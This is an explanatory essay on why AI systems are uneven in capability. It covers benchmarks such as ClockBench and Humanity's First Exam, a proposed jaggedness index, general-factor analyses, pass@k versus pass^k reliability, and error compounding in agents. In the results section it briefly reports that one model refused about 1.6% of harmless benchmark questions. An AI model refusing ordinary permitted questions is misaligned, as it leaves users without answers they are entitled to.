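# Why AI systems that perform at expert level in one setting can fail badly in another, and what this means for regulating them

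## What uneven capability is and how AI systems are tested

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's strengths and weaknesses compared with the usual pattern in people. The leading systems of late 2026 do research mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent results AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. The paper also reports that leading models from several companies give the wrong answer, instead of four, when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

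Reading an analogue clock is the best-known example. In September 2025 Alek Safar released ClockBench, a test with four questions about each of 180 clock faces. One requires a model to decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, to report the hours, minutes and anything else on the dial. The others involve adding or subtracting time, turning a hand through a given angle and converting between time zones (ClockBench, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*). At launch, the best of eleven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, while a group of five people scored 89.1% (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*). By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High had reached 50.6%, against 90.1% for people (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). In September 2026 Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* gave a newer score of 66.7%.

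The gap has therefore shrunk from about 76 percentage points to somewhat over 20 in a year, and clock reading may not serve as an example much longer. The size of the mistakes is perhaps more informative than the score. In the tests that Stanford HAI describes, the median error when models got the time wrong was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. A model's general ranking was also a poor guide to how well it read clocks. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between rival answers, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

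### Models, training and products

A language model is a program that predicts text. It consists of a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes how the network is trained. It receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should be likely and "grapes" very unlikely. A separate program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts.

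The method does not depend on English. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains a small model on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. He writes the solutions in an invented language of 17 symbols, which stand for the tiles, the empty square and the end of the game. Predicting the next symbol therefore means predicting the next move. The training rewards the model for imitating solved puzzles, and any grasp of the rules is a by-product.

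A network with only this training continues text rather than answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on smaller, more targeted sets of material, a step known as fine-tuning. They use examples of conversation and computer code, and they pay people to pick the best of several answers so that later answers resemble the preferred ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to work done after the initial training. Some of this work lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, which has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

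Fine-tuning can also have narrow effects. In a 2025 experiment described by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading familiar styles of clock but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

The model is only one component of what a customer uses. A chatbot or coding assistant also includes standing instructions, filters, a setting for how long the model works before it answers, and often tools such as web search. These additions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compares four model families on identical eye-test charts, where the task is to report which way each symbol points. In the products' fast mode, accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT. Grok scored 64.1% in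 fast mode and 96.6% in the slower "thinking" mode. Claude, reached through its programming interface, scored 98.6% with the full instructions and 50.1% with a reduced version of them. How well Claude reads an eye chart thus depends partly on what the user types.

The models behind these products are general-purpose: one model can perform many different tasks, and companies build it into many different products. A single-task system does one thing. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a paper about a program that draws clocks, offers indirect evidence of how the two kinds of system can differ. To check the drawings, the researchers had three other programs read the time from 960 pictures of clocks, all set to times whose minutes are not a multiple of five. ItsAboutTime, a comparatively small network that only reads clocks, read the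 requested time in 77.6% of the pictures, compared with 50.7% for GPT-5.6 and 46.7% for Claude Opus 5. Some of the drawings were wrong, so even a perfect reader would score below 100%. But a program that misreads a clock will seldom arrive at the requested time by accident, so the specialised program probably read many clocks correctly that the general-purpose models misread. The gap was smaller on quarter hours, which are presumably more familiar: GPT-5.6 scored 71.8% and Claude Opus 5 63.1%, against 77.7% for ItsAboutTime.

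Single-task programs are also easier to test for approval. An examiner can test a clock-reading program on a wide range of clocks and be more or less finished. No comparable set of tests covers a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new things to do with it.

### What a benchmark score contains

Most AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. For example, GSM8K contains over eight thousand school-level arithmetic word problems, while FrontierMath contains hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. The usual score is the share of tasks the system gets right.

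A single average of this kind cannot show unevenness, so researchers need a capability profile, which gives the system's results on each of a chosen set of tasks or abilities. Some researchers condense the profile into an index of jaggedness. Both the profile and the index depend on who chose the tasks and why. Kelly and colleagues wanted elementary questions that strong models sometimes get wrong. They kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it at least once, and they dropped any family of questions whose original version fewer than three in four people could solve. The resulting benchmark of 544 questions is good for finding weak spots but, as they acknowledge, a poor guide to how often a model fails on ordinary requests.

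Test scores can also overstate a system's ability. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that the training text may contain the test questions, or very similar ones, in which case the test measures memory. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Researchers noticed uneven capability in computers well before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has shaped seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for far less time, so what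 feels effortless to people may be harder to engineer.

Moravec separated reasoning from perception and movement. Current terms describe a more irregular boundary around the tasks that AI does well, with some very difficult tasks inside it and some apparently trivial ones outside. Kelly and colleagues credit these terms to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in their 2023 report on a field experiment with management consultants, and to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who published remarks on "jagged intelligence" in July 2024.

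By February 2026, the word "jagged" had appeared in a government-commissioned report. Bengio and colleagues, whose advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, use it to describe the capabilities of leading AI systems. Their examples of weakness are counting the objects in an image, working out how objects are positioned in physical space, and recovering from a simple mistake partway through a long task.

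Writers mean slightly different things by uneven capability. Bengio and colleagues mean success at hard tasks alongside failure at easier ones. Mitchell, in The Yale Review, emphasizes success and failure on similar problems, and also includes inconsistency. The distinction matters because these problems call for different remedies.

### Unevenness, inconsistency and poor transfer to use

Jaggedness, in the strict sense, means that a system is strong at one kind of task and weak at another. People can see it only by comparing results across tasks. The 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested were right 98% of the time on elementary mathematics and rule-following, but 83% of the time on questions about pictures.

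A system can also be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) put 161 questions about scientific images to each model three times. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of them (64%) correctly all three times. Many of its competitors solved a similar number of questions at least once, but fell behind because they did not do so consistently.

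Repeating a question distinguishes inconsistency from a missing ability. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on every model. If all six answers are wrong, the model seems to lack the ability, at least for that question in that wording. If some are right, the model has the ability but does not use it reliably. On their strictest measure, which requires success on every attempt and on slightly changed versions of the question, each kind of failure accounted for about half of the shortfall.

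Finally, a system can do well in tests and badly in actual use. In robotics, Stanford HAI reports that success on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, has reached 89.4%, while robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. Because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, the difference between them doesn't measure how much performance drops outside the laboratory. Still, a buyer who knew only the simulation score would be badly misled about how well robots do household tasks. Researchers call it an evaluation gap when results from before release fail to predict how useful or risky a system will be in use.

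Suppose a hospital finds that an AI system misreads some of its scans. If the system gives different answers for the same scan, running it several times and taking the majority answer may help. If it cannot recognise the condition, repeated runs won't help, but further training might. If the hospital's scanner produces images unlike those in the benchmark, the published score was little evidence of how well the system would perform there. A system can have more than one of these problems, which is partly why people confuse them.

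### Why the human pattern matters

People are uneven too. The volunteers and staff who take such tests make plenty of mistakes, some of them odd. Kelly and colleagues found that three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and three out of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Overall, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on pictures (84%).

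The models tended to do worst on the types of task that people did best. Across 19 types of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite orders and 0 means no relationship, though I would not rely on the exact number. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the tasks people did best and the models did worst.

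People and models answered partly different sets of questions, the people worked without calculators, and the researchers had picked the questions to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is somewhat reliable as evidence.

This matters because examiners, employers and legislators are used to human patterns of ability. A medical board tests a trainee on a sample of what a doctor must know. It does not check whether she can count the tablets in a dish, because it can almost always safely assume that she can. Mitchell observes in The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. She adds that exams such as the bar exam rely on the assumption that candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet, so a pass may predict less about a model than about a lawyer. Her first point may be a little too strong, because the models tested by Kelly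 and colleagues had difficulty with broadly the same categories. This suggests that there is a pattern to learn, though it differs from the one people know from dealing with each other.

When legal rules treat good test results as evidence about untested cases, or rely on a human reviewer to notice where a machine is likely to go wrong, they assume that AI systems follow the familiar human pattern, in which someone who can do difficult tasks can usually do easy ones too. A supervisor can sensibly check a junior colleague's difficult steps and skip the easy ones, but a supervisor who does the same with an AI system can miss a simple error, such as a miscounted row of objects.

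## Measuring how uneven a system is

One test may give a mark out of 15 in a mathematics contest and another a percentage of puzzles solved, so measuring how far an AI system departs from the human pattern requires a common scale. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose using the spread of human scores as this scale in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They offer a method and, apart from one small example, leave the measurement of actual models to later work.

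### The jaggedness profile and index

For each task, the method takes the model's score x, subtracts the human mean μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ, which describes how widely people's scores spread around the mean. The result is 0 for a model that matches the average person. It is +1 for a model one standard deviation above the average, which on a bell curve means ahead of about 84% of people. Models can be so far above people at some tasks that one result would swamp the rest, so Morris and colleagues clip each value at a limit C, for example 3:

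z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The set of these values across all tasks is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped value for task i, and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped values. J lies between 0 and C. It is 0 whenever the gap between the model and people has the same size and direction on every task, so a system can be much worse than people on every task and still count as perfectly smooth.

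The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for American school students. The human mean is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. People average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME and 41% on ARC-AGI-1, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%. Both models are well behind the current leaders and serve only as illustrations. The last row of the table applies the same formulas to a system that makes no mistakes.

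| | Mathematics (z′) | Puzzles (z′) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect marks | +2.50 | +1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values, or (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50. It fell by about 0.6 between the two models because the newer one gained 34 percentage points on the puzzles and had little left to gain in the contest. Morris and colleagues conclude that Gemini is becoming smoother and suggest tracking such changes across generations, partly as an early warning of risk.

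### Ceilings, baselines and the choice of tasks

A flawless system has a J of 0.47 rather than 0 because of the puzzle test's low ceiling. The average person already solves nearly two thirds of the puzzles, so nobody can score more than 1.57 standard deviations above the mean. A system with a perfect puzzle score would have a J of exactly 0 if it scored about 11.7 in the contest, and its J would rise if it then learned to answer the remaining questions. This is a practical problem, because LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a perfect score on AIME 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Once models get perfect scores on both tests, J depends only on how people scored.

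Individual people also have a J above zero. Morris and colleagues use group averages as the baseline because, as they acknowledge, no single person is equally good at everything. Suppose that people's scores on both tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. The average J of individuals would then be about 0.4, close to that of the flawless system. Roughly one person in 14 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, which had a J of 0.91, and one in 370 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a J of 1.50. The correlation is a guess, but the index would probably be much easier to interpret if researchers also published the J of individual people.

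The comparison also depends on which people set the baseline. Students can take the AIME only if they reach a cutoff in an earlier contest, according to Areteem, a provider of preparation courses, so Morris and colleagues treat the contest mean as an expert baseline. The puzzle mean comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), which tested 1,729 people without selecting them for puzzle skill. The example therefore compares Gemini with strong young mathematicians on one task and with more or less ordinary people on the other.

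Suppose instead that ordinary adults would average one correct answer in the contest, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 8.1 standard deviations above them. Clipping reduces this to 3, and J rises from 1.50 to 2.01. J would be 1.66 if C were 2.3, the 99th percentile, which Morris and colleagues also consider as a limit. The figures for ordinary adults are invented, but almost any realistic ones would make the model look more jagged than it does when compared with the contest's entrants.

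Human baselines can differ even within one benchmark. LeGris and Vong found that people solved 64.2% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set and 76.2% in the training set. With the training-set mean and the same spread, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would be 1.77, although the model would probably also do better on the easier puzzles. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in AI evaluation generally need more rigour and transparency. This is especially important for an index built on standard deviations, which requires a trustworthy spread as well as a trustworthy mean.

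The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. Gemini 3 Pro was already above the human average on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. But on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which the player must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026 (ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). The elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues picked for *Humanity's First Exam* would also tend to produce very low scores.

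By September the valley had largely disappeared, though how completely depended on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and the second run cost less. Morris and colleagues define their index for a bare model and unaided people. They note that measuring whole systems, with tools and interfaces, may be more relevant to users, and for buyers it almost certainly is.

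### What a single number hides

J does not show which tasks a system is weak at or how badly it does on the worst one. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been poor at mathematics and good at puzzles by the same margins, its index would still be 1.50. Suppose two systems are each tested on 20 tasks. The first scores two standard deviations above the human average on 19 tasks and three below it on the last, which gives a J of 1.09. The second scores 2.2 above the human average on ten tasks and exactly average on the other ten, which gives 1.10. Only the first has a weakness that could surprise a user, and if its weak task is recognising a drug overdose, the two systems call for very different precautions.

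The profile shows differences between tasks, but it can hide differences within a task, because each task score is itself an average. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of a mathematics benchmark on which the overall score was 54%, but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. A profile with a single bar for mathematics would have hidden this 47-point range.

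### Abilities, skills or uses

Morris and colleagues discuss three bases for a profile: cognitive abilities, practical skills and the uses that people make of AI in the world.

Cognitive abilities are the capacities psychologists distinguish in people, such as memory and reasoning. The leading theories have ten to twenty top-level abilities, few enough to show a user on one page. But a list drawn from human psychology may omit things that only machines do, and a high memory score is of little use to a buyer until someone shows that it predicts performance at work.

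Practical skills, such as coding and writing, are easier to interpret, and many benchmarks already test them. But there are so many that any short selection is somewhat arbitrary. O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, has 232 work activities, and the European Union's ESCO classification has about 14,000 skills. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) raise what seems a more serious objection in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. O\*NET's list of skills emphasises what distinguishes one worker from another rather than the basic capacities that all adults share, which an employer cannot take for granted in an AI system.

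A profile of uses would be based on records of what people and companies ask models to do. It would probably interest policymakers most, but it always lags behind the technology. It may also miss a model's weaknesses, because people presumably stop giving it tasks it keeps failing.

Cognitive abilities therefore look like the best starting point for finding unexpected weaknesses, but the available tests cover them very unevenly. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 research papers on language models into 14 domains of ability. Reasoning and understanding of meaning each featured in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. If a system's profile shows no weakness in one of those six, that may only be because tests are lacking.

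### Six systems with nearly the same profile

Prunty and colleagues built cognitive profiles of six AI systems in August 2026. They explain the idea with a high jumper. Knowing that she can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her jumps, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was. A test score likewise depends on how hard the questions are, so they set out to estimate the difficulty of each one.

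The researchers began with 18 abilities and about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much of each ability every question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities that the raters disagreed on and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions, because demanding questions tend to require several abilities at once. A statistical model then inferred each system's level on each dimension from its right and wrong answers. In this model, the chance of success rises with the margin by which the system's level exceeds the question's demand, and the ability with the smallest margin counts most.

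The systems were three Gemini models from Google and three smaller models from OpenAI. Their overall levels differed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 3.70 and four of the others between about 2.6 and 2.9, but they had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. On average, they scored highest on factual knowledge (5.59), social understanding (4.08) and language (4.02), and lowest on planning (1.99), reasoning about how to use things to reach a goal (1.22) and keeping track of objects (0.29). The two newest Gemini models stood out mainly in combining information and were not much better than the rest at knowledge or language. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stood out in planning, where it scored 4.25 against 2.37 for the next best system.

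The common shape is probably real, but the distances between the dimensions are less reliable. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a level-4 demand on one ability equals a level-4 demand on another. The estimate for factual knowledge is higher than the demand of any question in the set, so it is partly an extrapolation. The method also had the most difficulty separating the three weakest dimensions from the others. The contrast is much smaller in plain accuracy. The systems correctly answered 65.2% of the questions involving social understanding and 45.8% of those involving keeping track of objects. The sample is also narrow, with six systems from two developers. Because no people took the test, the profile compares a system's abilities with each other, not with the human pattern.

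### One general factor

Other researchers have looked at the same kind of data and found little unevenness. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68.

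A standard way to summarise such a pattern is to find the single weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum explains about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related technique to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found a share of 75%. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, and notes that the equivalent factor in people typically explains 40–60%.

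These percentages are probably inflated. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test because newer models are better. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem among the more than 4,000 models it analyzes, all with openly available parameters. Many are modified versions of a few originals, so they are not independent observations. The data still supported a general factor, but the best description added a separate factor for each benchmark. Krakauer also reports that the general factor's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later figure is based on four models, which is too few to establish a trend.

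The ADeLe Team, whose rating method Prunty and colleagues adapted, reject the approach. They argue that it is inconsistent to say that language models are jagged but have only one to three underlying capabilities. Another of their points largely removes this inconsistency. If nearly all models lack an ability, the lack explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis cannot find the ability.

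Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a test of law and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of counting, while people average 60 on the first and 95 on the second. A single factor explains all the variation between the models, since the best at law is also the best at counting. Yet every model scores above people at law and far below them at counting. The general factor describes how models differ from each other, and jaggedness describes how they differ from people. Six profiles of nearly the same shape at different heights are roughly what one would expect if both exist.

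Tasks that are hard for AI are not always hard for people, and this becomes visible when people are added to the analysis. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on the scale behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts in the subject. The order became sensible only after the researchers removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Missing data contributed to the odd result, because average people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the difficult ones. But the scale was also never designed for people. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), it defines difficulty as how hard a task is for AI models on average.

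The general factor does not explain why scores rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern, and Anthropic's Claude models dominate the first group. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and exceptional mathematics did not follow. The gap has since narrowed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within one point of their general index in mathematics, which could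 fit either account. If the world is mostly contingent, a rising general score is weak evidence about performance on tasks that no developer has had a reason to work on.

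## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most scores in a capability profile are averages over single attempts, and very different systems can have the same average. Suppose two systems both score 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Over four attempts, the first solves 50% of the tasks at least once and 50% every time. The second solves about 94% at least once and about 6% every time.

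Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It measures a system's capability ceiling, and researchers use it for computer code, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service programs, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts are correct, for work that has to go right every time. Pass^k measures part of a system's reliability floor, which also includes success on slightly changed versions of the task.

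### A worked example

Testers usually run each task more than k times and calculate both measures from the results. Suppose a model answers a question six times and is right five times. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers. Every pick includes a correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five picks leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. In general, if c of n attempts are correct,

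pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. A tempting shortcut is to raise the success rate to the power of k, but here that gives 48%, and with few attempts it comes out too high on average.

The formulas treat all attempts as interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is valid only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. For example, once a program has refunded a customer, its next attempt is no longer at the same task.

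Whether a system needs to succeed every time or only once depends largely on whether correct answers are easy to recognise. A proof checker rejects faulty proofs, so a mathematician can let a model fail 99 times and keep the hundredth attempt, provided the failures don't cost too much. A company that lets a program issue refunds has no such check. This is probably one reason the same systems can produce new theorems and still be hard to trust with routine work.

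### Results on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure what AI models can do reliably. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. In one family, the original asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, and a variant asks for the colours of the vowels. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, giving 16 correct answers out of 16.

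The table shows the five best models on this measure and three others. The third column of figures is the single-attempt score raised to the 16th power.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16, if errors were independent | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 59% | 85.8% |
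| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The top five models are right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but complete only 80.5% to 92.4% of families without an error. The family scores have margins of error of four to six percentage points, so the order within the top five is partly due to chance. Some of the lower scores also reflect refusals, which count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and its score would be 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct.

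The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the results don't measure error rates in ordinary use. However, 16 of the 18 models came out later, and the selection targeted mainly their predecessors. Tools would also change the results, since a model that can run code can count the letters in a word exactly.

People did less well on these questions than the word "easy" suggests. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final benchmark. Twelve of the models scored higher on single attempts, although their scores also cover the variants. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped the families that people found hardest; before that, it was 80.3%. Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, but if their slips were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get through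 a family without an error only about 21% of the time. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the best models are less dependable than a person on these questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because these models solve nearly every family at least once in 16 attempts. That test is lenient, since a model can pass it by answering only one of a family's four versions. The results for single questions suggest that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, usually does lack the ability when it fails. It solved 97.9% of questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% all four times, so when it failed a question, it nearly always failed every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the two figures are 83.6% and 52.6%. Taking the majority answer from several runs could therefore help Gemini considerably, but it would do almost nothing for GPT-6.2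 Astra.

### Where the errors fall

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of individual attempts. If those attempts were independent, it would have a 70% chance of getting all 16 right, with four attempts at each of four versions of a question. The measured figure was 92.4%. Nearly all of the difference comes from repeated attempts at the same version. Independent errors would give 91.5% for four attempts at one version, but the measured figure was 97.5%. If results were independent across the four versions, 97.5% on each would give 90.4% overall, two points below the measured 92.4%. Among the top 12 models, the gap between this last estimate and the measured result ranged from 1.9 to 7.8 points.

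Repeated attempts at a question can fail together without influencing one another. This can happen because some questions are much harder for the model than others, so it gets most questions right every time and a few wrong every time. More surprisingly, a failure on one version of a question indicates little about the other three. In most of the families where a leading model made any mistake, it made mistakes on just one version and answered the others correctly all six times. The originals and the variants were about equally difficult, so the researchers had not simply found wordings that happened to trip up the model and then written easier ones.

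Testers therefore usually learn more from varying a case than from repeating it. A single attempt at one question caught an error by GPT-6.2 Astra 2.2% of the time. Three more attempts at the same question raised this only to 2.5%, while four attempts at each of the four versions raised it to 7.6%. Since repeats add so little, trying each version once would probably find most of those errors with a quarter of the attempts. Repetition is more useful with an inconsistent model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one attempt at a question caught an error 31% of the time, and four attempts caught one 47% of the time.

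Different models often fail on the same version of a question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers. A question that one company's model gets wrong is therefore a good one to try on another's. For the same reason, a second opinion from a different model probably offers less protection than the two models' separate error rates would imply. People's results did not help predict which questions the models would fail. The models did slightly worse on questions that all four people had solved than on questions that one person had missed.

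### Pictures and thinking time

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. However, a language model assigned these causes (a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases). Also, 58% of the questions included a picture, so those questions would account for most of the errors even if they were no harder than the text-only ones.

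The evidence on thinking time is stronger. On the 16-attempt measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% at its low setting and 80.5% at its high one, which gives it more time to reason before answering. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures. Across the 18 models, more reasoning added an average of 30 points on logical deduction and two on counting objects. The deduction figure is rough because that category had only two families, but the larger categories show the same contrast. Presumably, reasoning for longer does little to help a model that has misread a picture.

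Lowering the setting can change which tasks a system does best, as well as how well it performs overall. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematics and rule-following and 90.2% on pictures. At its low setting, it scored 57.2% on mathematics and rule-following and 83.7% on pictures, so pictures became its stronger area. A customer who chooses the cheaper setting may therefore be buying a system with different weaknesses from the one in the published results. The effect varies between systems, and Gemini 4 Neon did as well at its low setting as at its highest.

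### Small errors over many steps

The tasks discussed so far have each been a single question. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running code and correcting the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the standard illustration of how errors compound. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, an agent gets through twenty steps without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. To finish 90% of tasks that take a hundred steps, an agent must get about 99.9% of its steps right.

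The calculation assumes that every error ruins the task, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose that an agent with a 95% success rate per step notices and repairs four out of five of its errors. Its effective success rate rises to 99% per step, and it completes the twenty steps 82% of the time instead of 36%. Learning to recover from errors can improve reliability as much as making fewer of them. But an agent can only recover from errors that it notices and can undo, and it may neither notice a payment to the wrong account nor be able to reverse it.

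METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the AI takes. METR runs each agent on a large set of software tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

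The choice of threshold makes a large difference. According to values Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours. Across six recent models, the 50% horizon was between four and ten times as long as the 80% horizon. The estimates are very uncertain (the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from five to 61 hours), but the gap is substantial on any reasonable reading.

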